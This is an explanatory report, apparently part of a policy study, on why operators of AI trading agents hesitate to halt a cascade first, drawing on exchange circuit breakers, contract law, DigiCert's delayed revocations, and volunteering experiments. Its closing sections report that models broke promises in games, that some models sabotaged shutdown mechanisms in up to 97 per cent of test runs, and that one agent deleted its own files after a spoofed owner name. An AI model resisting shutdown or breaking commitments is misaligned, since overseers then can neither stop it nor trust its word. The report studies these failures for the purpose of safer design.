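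Clapham and colleagues attribute the rivals' losses to traders who take their prices from the main market. High-frequency trading firms, which use fast software to post prices on several venues at once, need Xetra to know what a share is worth and to sell shares they don't want to hold. When Xetra stops continuous trading, posting prices elsewhere becomes riskier, so many of them withdraw. As evidence, the study found that trade shifted further towards Xetra in shares with more high-frequency activity, which it estimated from the number of orders per completed trade.

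Trade also shifted further towards Xetra in shares whose trading was more spread out across venues. Clapham and colleagues take this to mean that fragmentation strengthens the main market's pull. Part of the result may be arithmetic. If nearly all trade on rival venues stops during an interruption, the drop will be larger in shares where those venues had more of the trade beforehand.

On days when interruptions hit many shares, the shift towards Xetra was smaller and rivals kept more of the trade, which is less reassuring for anyone planning for a cascade. The paper suggests that traders find market-wide news easier to judge than a sudden jump in one share, so they need Xetra's price less. A cascade among agents may affect many products at once, but its cause would probably be harder to see than a central bank's announcement. It is hard to say whether customers would wait or switch in that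 case.

### Other halts on other exchanges

A larger European sample shows a similar pattern. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, covered 8,896 halts on 3,360 securities between April and December 2016. When a security's main market halted, trading on smaller "satellite" markets fell drastically even though they stayed open, because investors waited for the main market's auction price. The paper calls this a "hidden" circuit breaker. Because data on each venue's trigger settings were lacking, the paper treats all halts alike, so its results don't show which designs keep customers waiting.

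Evidence from New York is more mixed. Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides studied shares whose opening the NYSE had delayed while other venues were already trading. Volume on those venues rose significantly, according to Clapham and colleagues, and the trades there helped to establish the price, though at very high cost and with more volatility. An older study by Fabozzi and Ma found that during NYSE halts, volume was lower but volatility higher on the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade outside the exchange. The NYSE dominated trading in its shares in both periods, so dominance alone doesn't keep customers from going elsewhere.

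Customers can also turn to a different product. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) examined whether a halt in one share on the London Stock Exchange disturbed the others in their Bank of England working paper, *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*. Their data covered 600 shares in July and August 2011 and included more than 169 halts. To judge what would have happened without a halt, they matched each one with a "near-halt" at a similar date and time of day, when some share came within one per cent of its limit but kept trading.

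During real halts, volatility in the other shares was about half a standard deviation lower, and their spreads narrowed slightly. Their trading volume did not change significantly, so there is no sign that traders moved their money into substitutes. The lower volatility is also a measured benefit of one halt to parties that did not halt. But all these shares traded on one exchange, and the period included no market-wide crisis of the most severe kind. In US data, Cui and Gozluklu found that halts in single shares led to large price movements and heavier trading in others, though they studied only 54 halts.

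### When customers wait and when they leave

How much business a halting exchange loses depends largely on its role in setting prices. During Xetra's auction, a trader could still buy on Chi-X but had no reliable way of knowing whether the price was fair, so waiting two minutes was better than guessing. In the delayed New York openings, other venues established prices without the NYSE, and customers traded there.

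The loss of business also depends on whether customers can wait. On 6 May 2010 many sellers had left *stop-loss* orders, which turn into instructions to sell at any available price once a share falls to a set level. These orders aren't held back for a better price, so if one venue slows down they go to whichever is still open. Xetra's interruptions were short and it kept accepting orders during them, so a trader who wanted to sell could join the auction without looking for another venue.

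When one agent operator halts alone, the fault may move to its competitors along with the business. If reseller B pauses when A's mistaken order for 400 servers arrives, A's agent still has its instruction to buy and may simply ask C and D. They may have less stock or less cautious software, and the cascade could start there instead. Replenishment points drew the same criticism, and it is a reason to send a shared signal as well as halt.

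### Hub or replaceable seller

A designer can use these findings to predict who would lose most by halting first. A *hub* is a participant that others rely on to set their prices or complete their own trades. When it stops, much of the surrounding trade stops too, so rivals have little to gain. A *replaceable seller* has customers who can get the same thing elsewhere on similar terms, so its rivals gain the business it loses.

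Past outages show which of the two an operator is. Most operators have been offline alone at some point, for maintenance or because of a fault, and the marketplace's records will show what their rivals sold during that time. The designer should compare those sales with the same hour on neighbouring days, much as Brugler and colleagues matched halts with near-halts, and then calculate

diversion = change in rivals' sales ÷ sales lost by the operator that stopped.

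A result near 1 means that rivals picked up all the business the operator lost, so the operator is replaceable. A result near 0 means that customers waited or gave up. For Xetra the figure is about −0.7, because its rivals lost roughly 70 cents of turnover for every euro it lost.

The same records can supply the rest of the estimate. Orders delayed until after the outage can be used to estimate *a*, and the operator's share of its regular customers' purchases a month later gives an idea of *r*. But planned maintenance takes place in calm conditions, and customers who knew about it may have bought early. Unplanned outages during busy periods are a better guide to losses in a cascade, though there will be fewer of them.

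The resellers look replaceable on this test. A customer whose agent gets no reply from A can ask B a moment later, and both use the same servers. If the five resellers split the market equally, trade is also far more dispersed than in the German stocks. Clapham and colleagues measured dispersion with an index that equals the number of venues when all are the same size. The index would be 5 for the resellers, but it averaged 1.9 to 2.3 for the German stocks and never exceeded 2.6 for any stock in any quarter. Clapham and colleagues warn that coordination may become necessary once traders no longer agree on one dominant venue, so their finding that customers wait is weak evidence that the resellers' customers would too.

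E is a partial exception because C and D buy replacement stock from it when they run short. If E pauses, they can keep selling only until their stock runs out. E's rivals would gain business at first, then gain less as the cascade used up stock, which an outage on a quiet day wouldn't reveal.

The marketplace is the clearest example of a hub, because every price and order passes through it. If it pauses, customers can leave only by contracting directly or using another platform. The next table compares a replaceable reseller with a hub. Both earn the same hourly margin and close for an hour. The table assumes the hub loses one order in ten and all its customers return.

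| | Replaceable reseller | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Orders lost during the hour | 27,000 | 3,000 |
| Business that stays away afterwards | 120,000 | 0 |
| Claims and blame | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Total cost of halting first, in dollars | 200,000 | 56,000 |

By Bilodeau and Slivinski's reasoning, such a low cost makes a hub a natural choice to send the signal, provided a cascade would cost it more than 56,000 dollars. The marketplace may not meet that condition if it collects its fees even when trades turn out to be mistakes. Claims against it could also exceed 53,000 dollars, because a mistaken pause would interrupt all five resellers and their customers, and the lack of competition that keeps its lost trade small would leave those customers with no alternative.

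Stock exchanges resemble the marketplace more closely than the resellers, because an exchange and a marketplace both host other parties' trades. A reseller trades on its own account, like one of the firms that post prices on Xetra, and none of these studies measured what a single trading firm loses when it withdraws while its competitors stay. The figures in the reseller's column are therefore assumptions based on how easily customers can switch, and an operator would need its own outage records to replace them.

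## Lowering the cost of halting through contracts, legal protection and compensation

Claims and blame account for 53,000 of the 200,000 dollars that a replaceable reseller loses by halting first, and nearly all of the hub's 56,000. Contracts and laws largely determine these costs, so a designer can reduce them by changing the terms. If legal protection removed them all, the reseller's cost would fall to 147,000 dollars. With five operators, the chance that none halts would fall from 13.4 to 9.1 per cent if they can't see one another's choices, and the mean wait would fall from 96 seconds to 71 if they can. The lost trade would remain, and only compensation can reduce that loss.

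There is some evidence that legal obstacles often prevent a stop. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, incidents of economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional basis for stopping, while incidents involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. A cascade among trading agents belongs to both groups, so better contracts won't help a firm whose stop mechanism doesn't work.

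### Breach of contract

A reseller that pauses still owes its customers what it promised them. In common-law countries, a firm that delivers late generally owes damages even if it had a good reason, because liability for breach doesn't usually depend on fault. If B has promised a hospital 40 servers by Friday and its pause makes them late, the hospital can claim the extra cost of buying elsewhere, even though B paused to protect C, D and E.

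A *force majeure* clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. It fits a voluntary halt badly, because B chose to stop systems that still worked. An operator that honours the signal has a better case if the marketplace has suspended its account, since it then can't trade. Ordinary force majeure clauses may therefore give more protection to the firms that wait than to the firm that halts first.

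Many such clauses list government orders, but a halt can affect more customers than the order requires. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It isn't clear that a clause about government orders would excuse a supplier for cutting off customers the order didn't cover.

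A *suspension clause* fits better, because it lets a supplier pause its service for reasons listed in the contract. The usual reasons are maintenance or a threat to the supplier's own systems, though, and B may need to halt while its own systems are healthy. A clause written for a shared stop signal would have to settle these points:

| Point | Possible term | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
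| Ground for halting | The operator honestly believes, on evidence it has logged, that a cascade may be under way | A customer shows that no cascade existed and claims damages |
| Deadlines | Delivery dates move back by the length of the pause | The contract allows the halt but still treats late delivery as a breach |
| Open orders | Orders and deposits stay as they are until the pause ends | Customers cancel at once and spread the fault |
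| Length | One hour, renewable only if the marketplace agrees | An operator uses the clause to escape a bad deal |
| Court orders | Customers accept money as a sufficient remedy | A customer asks a court to forbid the halt |

Lawyers would probably argue most about what should justify a halt. Requiring only an honest belief that a halt was needed protects the operator who sends the signal well, even if that operator was careless. Requiring a reasonable belief is stricter, but the sender can't be sure that a judge will agree months later. Requiring logged evidence is a compromise, because a reviewer can check the log without deciding whether the operator was right.

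The marketplace can put the clause in its standard terms, which bind all five resellers at once. Each reseller would still have to add the clause to contracts it makes elsewhere.

### A stop that a court delayed

Web certificates show why the last row of the table matters. A *certificate authority* is a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Industry rules require it to revoke a faulty certificate by a fixed deadline, even if the customer has no replacement ready and its site may stop working.

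In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had not properly checked whether some customers controlled their web domains. It announced that it would revoke more than 83,000 certificates within 24 hours, according to The Hacker News' *DigiCert to Revoke 83,000+ SSL Certificates Due to Domain Validation Oversight* (2024). Alegeus Technologies, a health-industry company, asked a court for a *temporary restraining order*, a short-term ban that a judge can impose in urgent cases.

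*Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (CA/B Forum, 2025), a presentation to the body that writes the certificate rules, reports that DigiCert's notice went out on the evening of 29 July. Alegeus requested a restraining order the next morning and got it that afternoon, about 20 hours after the notice. Alegeus argued that millions of consumers would suffer, that DigiCert had caused the problem and would lose nothing by waiting, and that DigiCert had a contractual duty to provide valid certificates.

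DigiCert had a strong answer to the contract argument, because the Forum's rules require customers to accept that an authority may revoke a certificate immediately when the rules demand it. But according to the presentation, the court had not received all the contract documents. A firm that relies on a halting clause should therefore be ready to send a judge the contract, the rule and an explanation of the public benefit within hours.

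The order protected only Alegeus, but less than an hour later, by its own timeline, DigiCert decided to delay revocation by up to 120 hours for every affected certificate. The order may not have been the main reason, since DigiCert had already been talking to browser makers that day about customers who ran critical infrastructure and, according to DigiCert (2024), couldn't replace their certificates in time without interrupting services. It finished revoking the certificates on 3 August.

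DigiCert also had a strong reason not to delay. About a month earlier, Google Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting certificates from Entrust, another authority, and many of Entrust's failures involved late revocation (*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, 2024). DigiCert still stopped days late, despite a duty to stop, a contractual right to stop and the threat of a severe penalty for delay.

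In March 2025 the rules still gave authorities the right to revoke immediately. The presentation to the Forum proposed defending that right by requiring authorities to oppose restraining orders, refining the contract terms and publishing the names of customers who obtain such orders.

A restraining order is a smaller threat to a short pause, because a ten-minute halt would end long before a customer could reach a judge. The resellers would mainly face damages claims afterwards. A restraining order could matter if they stayed closed for a day or more while working out which orders to keep. A would then be in the weakest position, because its customers could argue, as Alegeus did, that it was making them bear the consequences of its own mistake.

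### Blame for false and missed alarms

A false alarm leaves a message with a sender and a time, along with a list of interrupted orders. If five firms all fail to raise a needed alarm, each has logs of only its own systems and can argue that another was better placed to notice. Suppose outside customers lose 500,000 dollars in either case. They know whom to sue over a false alarm, but if the five firms split the loss from a missed one equally, each would pay at most 100,000 dollars. The claims might also fail altogether, because firms often have no legal duty to warn others about a danger they didn't create. Perez notes that US law doesn't assign responsibility when a stop fails, comes too late or was unwarranted.

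Even a justified halt can look like a false alarm. If B's signal ends the cascade after ten seconds, customers see the interruption but not the losses it prevented. The marketplace could reduce this problem by saving every operator's open orders when the pause begins, so that someone can later simulate what would have happened without it.

The marketplace could also pause all five resellers at once without naming the one that sent the stop signal. The sender would then not lose customers before the others did, and it would avoid much of the blame. The marketplace would still need to record who sent the signal, because otherwise a reseller that had fallen behind on its deliveries could stop the market whenever it liked.

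Blame also falls on the employee who makes the decision. The blackout of August 2003 affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Grid operators can sometimes prevent a wider failure by *load shedding*, deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the network running. One recommendation from the two governments' task force in 2004 was to "shield operators who initiate load shedding pursuant to approved guidelines from liability or retaliation".

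The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006) says that some US state regulators then stated informally that existing protection was adequate. The federal energy regulator offered to consider, case by case, utilities' requests to limit liability in their tariffs (their published terms of service). Canadian provinces and territories reported that their existing rules were sufficient. The industry's reliability council adopted standards on when to shed load manually. The report presumes that operators who followed these standards had adequate protection, and it lists no new statute.

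The Task Force concluded that no further action was necessary but warned that retaliation could strongly discourage operators from shedding load in time. A regulator's informal opinion gives little reassurance to an operator who has to decide within minutes whether to cut power to a city.

Tying protection to approved guidelines would also suit agent operators, since a written rule protects the person who follows it and limits what that person may do. Each reseller could name the staff on each shift who may invoke the signal and promise not to discipline anyone who follows the guidelines. Limiting liability to customers is harder for resellers than for a utility, whose tariff can apply to all its customers at once. The marketplace's terms are the nearest equivalent, but they don't cover people who buy elsewhere.

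### When a joint pause looks like a boycott

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit trade. A *group boycott* is an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone, and an agreement to reduce supply can raise prices for everyone. A pact under which five resellers stop selling at the same time could resemble either. Suspicion would be reasonable, because when the resellers' cascade reverses and prices fall, every firm that bought at the higher price would gain if the market closed until prices recovered.

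Separate decisions to halt are much safer legally, but they leave each reseller waiting for another to halt first. An agreement to halt carries less legal risk if the marketplace writes the rule, applies it to every participant and fixes the length of the pause in advance. The trigger should depend on signs of faulty orders, not on falling prices, and the signal should carry no information about prices, stock or customers. These precautions would help less if the resellers owned the marketplace or voted on its rules, because an authority could then treat the rule as an agreement between them.

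The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts rival firms from US antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. At the start of December 2026, it was due to expire on 11 December. It has lapsed twice, during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, committee chairman Rand Paul wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Some lawmakers feared that the defence bill might fail, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

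Even if Congress renews it unchanged, the Act would cover little of a shared stop. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) limits a "cybersecurity threat" to actions that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm an information system. A hijacked agent that places false orders would probably qualify, but A's agent probably wouldn't, because it used an outdated spending limit and nobody was trying to harm anything.

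| Part of the stop | If someone hijacked A's agent | If A's agent used an outdated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for sending the warning | Protected | Arguable |
| Antitrust exemption for sending the warning | Applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| Customers' claims after an operator halts | Not protected | Not protected |
| Agreement among rivals to halt together | Not protected | Not protected |

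The liability protection arguably covers a warning about the outdated limit, because it also applies to warnings about a "security vulnerability", a flaw that could help someone defeat a security control. An agent that checks its spending authority only once may have such a flaw. The antitrust exemption is narrower because it covers only information that helps to deal with a threat.

The lower half of the table depends less on the cause. Under the U.S. Code, a firm may take defensive measures on its own systems, which could include pausing its agents. But the liability protection covers only monitoring and sharing, and the Act leaves private contracts unchanged. It expressly does not permit boycotts and creates no duty to act on a warning. A court might read some of these provisions differently, but it would need a very strained reading to protect a joint halt.

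A safe harbour for a shared stop signal would have to cover both sending the signal and pausing in response, whether the cause is an honest mistake or an attack. It would have to bar damages claims over a good-faith halt and exempt a short joint pause from competition law, provided the firms exchange no commercial information. It should also be permanent, because staff can't rely on a protection if they first have to check whether Congress has renewed it.

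### Paying the operator that halts

Compensation can cover lost trade, which legal protection does not. Suppose the five resellers pay into a pool in advance, and the pool repays 80 per cent of the cost of halting to whoever sends the signal. The sender's cost falls from 200,000 dollars to 40,000, so *c/b* falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If the operators can't see one another's choices, each now halts with a probability of 55 per cent, up from 33. The chance that nobody halts falls from 13.4 per cent to 0.04^(5/4), or 1.8 per cent.

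If the five operators can see one another, the mean wait falls from 96 seconds to about 19. Together they then expect to lose about 160,000 dollars while they wait and 200,000 through the halt itself, a total of 360,000 dollars compared with 1,000,000 without the pool. The pool pays 160,000 dollars of the halt loss, which costs each member 32,000 dollars.

Operators need to fund the compensation pool in advance because firms that have just lost money in a cascade will be slow to pay a rival. The pool should pay according to a schedule based on each operator's outage records. This avoids long arguments about losses and stops operators from claiming for sales that were only delayed. An independent administrator should hold the records, since rivals that shared their margins with each other would create another competition problem.

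The resellers could go further and take each payout only from the deposits of the four operators that didn't send the signal. Each would pay 40,000 dollars, the same as the sender's remaining cost. The advantage of waiting would then fall from 236,750 dollars to 36,750, the value of the trade that each waiting operator picks up. An 80 per cent payout splits the cost equally only because there are five operators. Ten operators would need 90 per cent, and two would need 50.

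### Limiting false alarms

The drawback is that lowering the cost of halting also lowers the cost of misusing the signal. An operator that expects nobody else to act gains by halting whenever the chance of a real cascade is greater than *c/b*. That threshold is 20 per cent without the pool and 4 per cent with it. At a 4 per cent chance, 24 out of 25 alarms would be false, and each false alarm would interrupt the other four firms and their customers.

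One remedy is to reduce the cost of halting for a false alarm. The table assumes that a halt costs 200,000 dollars whether or not the cascade is real, and prevents a loss of 1,000,000 dollars if the cascade is real.

| Repaid if the cascade was real | Repaid if the alarm was false | Chance of a cascade above which halting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
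| 80% | Nothing | 17% |

If the pool pays nothing for false alarms, an operator that is certain of a cascade still has the full incentive to halt, but one in doubt is nearly as reluctant to halt as before. That reluctance is a problem because operators will rarely be certain in the first minutes, when a halt would save the most. Repaying half the cost of a false alarm is a reasonable starting point if false alarms turn out to be rare.

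Someone then has to decide whether an alarm was false, and the halt may have removed the evidence by ending the cascade early. A fair review would consider what the operator could see when it halted and use the saved orders to simulate what would have happened without the halt. The reviewers shouldn't come from the other four firms, which have an interest in refusing to pay. Reviewers' mistakes also weaken the pool. If operators expect reviewers to reject one genuine claim in four, the average repayment falls to 60 per cent and the chance that nobody halts rises from 1.8 per cent to 4.3 per cent.

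A *deductible*, the part of a loss that the claimant bears itself, is simpler because nobody has to decide whether the cascade was real. The 20 per cent that the sender still pays is already a deductible. The pool could raise it for each further claim in the same year, which would discourage careless operators. But an operator that had already made two claims through bad luck would then have less reason than others to send a stop signal during a real cascade.

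The pool should also pay an operator whose own agent caused the fault, even if the other members resent it. A may be the first to know that its spending limit was wrong, and excluding it from compensation would give it a reason to keep quiet. The pool can cover 80 per cent of A's cost of halting while A still owes B for the 400 servers.

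## What happened when stopping was left to volunteers

The predictions for the five resellers assume that each operator works out what halting would cost and acts on the answer. Economists have tested that assumption in laboratories with small sums of money, and people mostly volunteer more often than the theory predicts. But the participants knew that someone had to act, and a firm in the first minute of a cascade does not know this.

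### One decision each

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) describes an unusually large experiment on the volunteer's dilemma. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each chose once whether to volunteer, without seeing anyone else's choice. They were in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, and knew the size of their group. If at least one member volunteered, everyone in the group received 10 euros. If nobody did, nobody received anything. Volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others.

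The predictions in the table come from the same formula as the resellers' 33 per cent chance of halting.

| Group size | Cost of volunteering | Members who volunteered | Prediction | Groups with a volunteer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 euros | 31% | 29% | 22 of 33 | 65% |
| 3 | 8 euros | 20% | 11% | 13 of 32 | 28% |
| 15 | 5 euros | 20% | 5% | 6 of 6 | 52% |
| 15 | 8 euros | 11% | 2% | 6 of 6 | 21% |
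| 39 | 5 euros | 23% | 2% | 1 of 1 | 51% |
| 39 | 8 euros | 23% | 1% | 1 of 1 | 20% |
| 103 | 5 euros | 21% | 1% | 1 of 1 | 50% |
| 92 | 8 euros | 18% | under 1% | 1 of 1 | 20% |

At the lower cost, groups of three behaved almost exactly as predicted, and a third of them earned nothing. At the higher cost they did better than predicted, but more than half still failed. The prediction was badly wrong for the larger groups. In groups of a hundred, about one person in five volunteered, though the theory predicted that almost nobody would.

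In the larger groups, this meant duplicated effort. About 22 of the 103 people in one group each spent 5 euros when one payment would have been enough. That group still earned 90 per cent of its maximum possible earnings, while groups of three averaged 61 per cent at the lower cost and 34 per cent at the higher cost.

People still seem to volunteer less often in larger groups after repeated play. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had groups of 2 to 12 play for 20 rounds and found this drop, which the theory predicts. But groups with no volunteer at all became rarer as size increased, which contradicts the theory. They explain the result with a model called *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one.

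In a large group, even a little of this unpredictability makes it likely that someone will halt. Suppose each operator independently has a 5 per cent chance of halting for reasons that its payoffs don't capture, such as a cautious engineer on duty. The chance that at least one operator halts for such a reason is 23 per cent with five operators and 92 per cent with fifty. But cautious engineers would also sometimes signal a stop when no cascade was under way, so a large market may have more trouble with false alarms than with nobody signalling.

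A marketplace needs only one stop signal, and the later experiments suggest that the chance of getting one rises with the number of operators. Older research on emergencies is often taken to show the opposite. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Darley and Latané, an accomplice pretended to have a seizure, and people were less likely to report it when they thought more bystanders were present. Diekmann connects the volunteer's dilemma to this "diffusion of responsibility". But as Kopányi-Peuker points out, each group in that experiment contained only one real participant, so it can't show whether a real group would have failed to report the seizure.

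Five resellers are near the small end of the range of group sizes, where groups did fail. But halting costs a reseller only a fifth of what it stands to save, compared with a half or four-fifths in the Amsterdam and Valencia experiment. If firms behaved as the participants did, the predicted 13.4 per cent of cascades in which nobody halts would be about right or too high.

Firms may well do worse than the participants did. *Let George Do It*, an experiment with groups of two to eight, was designed to classify people by their motives for helping, and some of them preferred to be the one who helped. An employee of a reseller may feel the same way, but stopping would mean spending the firm's money, delaying its customers' orders, and explaining this to a manager.

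Kopányi-Peuker summarises two results that bear on the design of a stop signal. Healy and Pate put players in groups of two or six and gave them different costs for volunteering. Players with higher costs volunteered less, which supports choosing a sender that has little to lose. Murnighan and colleagues asked students about imaginary cases in which a group needed several volunteers, and more of them offered to volunteer as the required number rose. That is mildly encouraging for a market in which three of five operators must halt, but the students had no money at stake.

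### Waiting for the last second

People who can watch one another tend to wait. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues gave groups of three students two minutes for one of them to volunteer by clicking a button. If nobody clicked, each student earned 1 dollar. The first click ended the round, and the volunteer earned 1.25 dollars while the other two earned 2 dollars each. The 150 students played ten rounds, with new groups each time.

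Someone volunteered in 84.2 per cent of rounds, well above the 54 per cent that the theory predicts if identical players behave alike. But two-thirds of the volunteers clicked in the last two seconds. So about 28 per cent of rounds ended before the last two seconds, 56 per cent ended during them with a volunteer, and 16 per cent ended with no volunteer.

A halt in the last two seconds of a cascade would save almost nothing. But the students had no reason to hurry, because waiting cost them nothing until the two minutes ran out. Each reseller loses about 1,667 dollars for every second it waits, so it should act sooner. Kopányi-Peuker also reports that in an experiment by Otsubo and Rapoport, people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicted. These experiments don't show how late a real operator would stop.

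The students became less cooperative with experience. Groups found a volunteer in 88.4 per cent of the first five rounds but only 80 per cent of the last five. Firms could likewise respond less to later alarms if they learn from early ones that somebody else usually acts.

Women volunteered 3.4 times in ten rounds on average, and men 2.3 times. When Babcock and colleagues ran sessions with only men or only women, the difference disappeared. They conclude that the difference came mainly from what people expected of one another, since participants who believed that women would volunteer had less reason to volunteer themselves. In another experiment, an outsider asked one member of each group to volunteer. The outsiders asked women more often, and women agreed more often.

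Operators could form similar expectations. A reseller that sends the signal in one cascade may find the other four waiting for it to do so in the next. That would be a good arrangement if the others paid the reseller, as they would through a compensation pool. Without payment, the firm that volunteered the first time bears the cost repeatedly and may eventually stop volunteering.

Babcock and colleagues also studied a request sent to everyone at once, in which a university emailed 3,271 faculty members to ask for committee volunteers. Ninety-two per cent ignored the message and 3.7 per cent, about 120 people, volunteered. At that rate, a request to five operators would find no volunteer 83 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, since a professor who ignores the email doesn't lose a million dollars, but it suggests that a marketplace with doubts about a trading pattern should ask a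 particular operator to check it instead of sending a general notice.

### When the volunteers are language models

The experiments so far give operators little reason to rely on their agents to decide when to stop, even though agents can react faster than staff.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise (2026)* studied whether nine frontier models (the most capable of their time) kept public promises in several games. In the volunteer's dilemma, the average "lying rate" across the models was 35 to 41 per cent in groups of three to ten, with no steady rise or fall as group size increased. Not every broken promise harms the group, because the paper counts some opportunities to break one as "win-win". Still, a model's announcement that it will halt is weak evidence that it will.

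Different models may also behave differently. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society (2025)* describes a simulation in which agents chose moves that could help or harm themselves and the group. Their behaviour split into two types, one self-interested and the other accepting a loss to benefit the group. Changing the prompt didn't remove the split, which the paper attributes to the models themselves. If this carries over to trade, an operator's choice of model may partly determine how its agents behave in a cascade, before it writes any instructions about stopping.

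Competition between firms could then favour agents that contribute too little. *Cooperation Without Adaptation (2026)* uses a *collective-risk dilemma*, a game in which players give up some of their money to avoid a loss that may hit the whole group. It also simulates higher-earning agents replacing the others. Among agents that played only in one small group, this process favoured the one that contributed least, and the group succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, it favoured agents that paid exactly their fair share, at least when the risk was moderate or high.

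The resellers look more like the small group, because the same five firms meet every day. If each copies whichever agent earned the most last quarter, they may all end up with the one that is slowest to halt.

If a test group contains only copies of one model, an agent that responds to the size of the danger can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. A marketplace trying to predict how its participants' agents will behave should therefore test them in groups of mixed models and vary the stakes.

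Agents may also fail to stop when told to. Perez summarises a study in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Rates that high come from artificial situations. In a set of realistic, harmless scenarios, Chen and colleagues found resistance to shutdown at a rate of roughly 16 per cent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour they measured.

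In a live deployment, an agent failed in the opposite way, shutting itself down and deleting its files because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. An operator can avoid depending on the model in either case. As Perez explains, a model's output becomes an action only when ordinary software carries it out, so an operator can pause an agent by withdrawing its credentials or closing its account.

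### Who stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents to develop the classification. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then each classified the other 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. He resolved their disagreements by rules he fixed beforehand and removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

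The breakdown of the remaining 1,213 incidents shows how small a part voluntary decisions played.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body stopped the system | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government agency or executive ordered a stop | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system worked | 32 | 2.6% |
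| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28.0% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 41.7% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10.4% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist messages, so that case belongs in the first row. A security robot at a Californian shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm, so this case belongs among the failures.

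In about 580 incidents somebody could have stopped the system, and in roughly two out of five of them somebody did. This doesn't show that anyone was free-riding. Perez counts a stop as available if any actor could press a switch or use a legal power, so the people who failed to act include officials as well as operators. Most of the incidents also involved only one firm's system, so there was no rival to wait for.

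What was missing in the other cases depended on the harm and on the system:

| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that acted autonomously, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

A cascade among trading agents would cause economic harm through autonomous systems, so it falls into two rows that support opposite conclusions. The last row is less useful here because only 6 of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A firm can usually switch off a purchasing agent more easily than a moving car. For the resellers, who has the authority to stop trading therefore probably matters more than it would appear from that row.

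Autonomous systems were also the most likely to be halted, at 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of systems that did not act by themselves. Perez is cautious about this result because the two models agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it.

They agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The finding that stops were rare is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why they were rare.

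The database records reported harms, so it tends to miss cases where an operator halted in time and may have prevented a harm that would have made news. Careful classification can't remove this bias. Perez notes that the database also includes near harms, which reduces the bias, but nobody knows by how much.

The database contains 241 incidents with a stop and 972 without, a failure rate of 80 per cent. If stopped incidents were half as likely to be recorded as the others, the true share of stops would be about 33 per cent. If they were a quarter as likely, it would be about 50 per cent, and if a tenth as likely, about 71 per cent. The reported failure rate is therefore compatible with operators stopping most faults without reporting them. A marketplace that wants a better estimate would have to log every pause, including uneventful ones.

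### Laboratories that held back

The companies that develop the most capable AI models compete closely, and in 2026 several of them delayed or withdrew products. These episodes show how competitors talk about stopping alone, but they involved developing and releasing models, not halting agents that were trading with other firms. They also took weeks, while a cascade might take minutes.

Anthropic disputed the US order that led it to withdraw two models in June. According to Perez, it argued, among other things, that other public models had comparable capabilities. In a cascade that one halt can't stop, an operator could similarly argue that stopping its own agents achieves nothing while everyone else's are still running. Anthropic restored access in stages and had redeployed the public model worldwide by 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

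OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in the same period because the government asked it to. The government was relying on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest. Both companies held back after a public authority asked them to, so neither episode shows that a laboratory will stop first without being asked.

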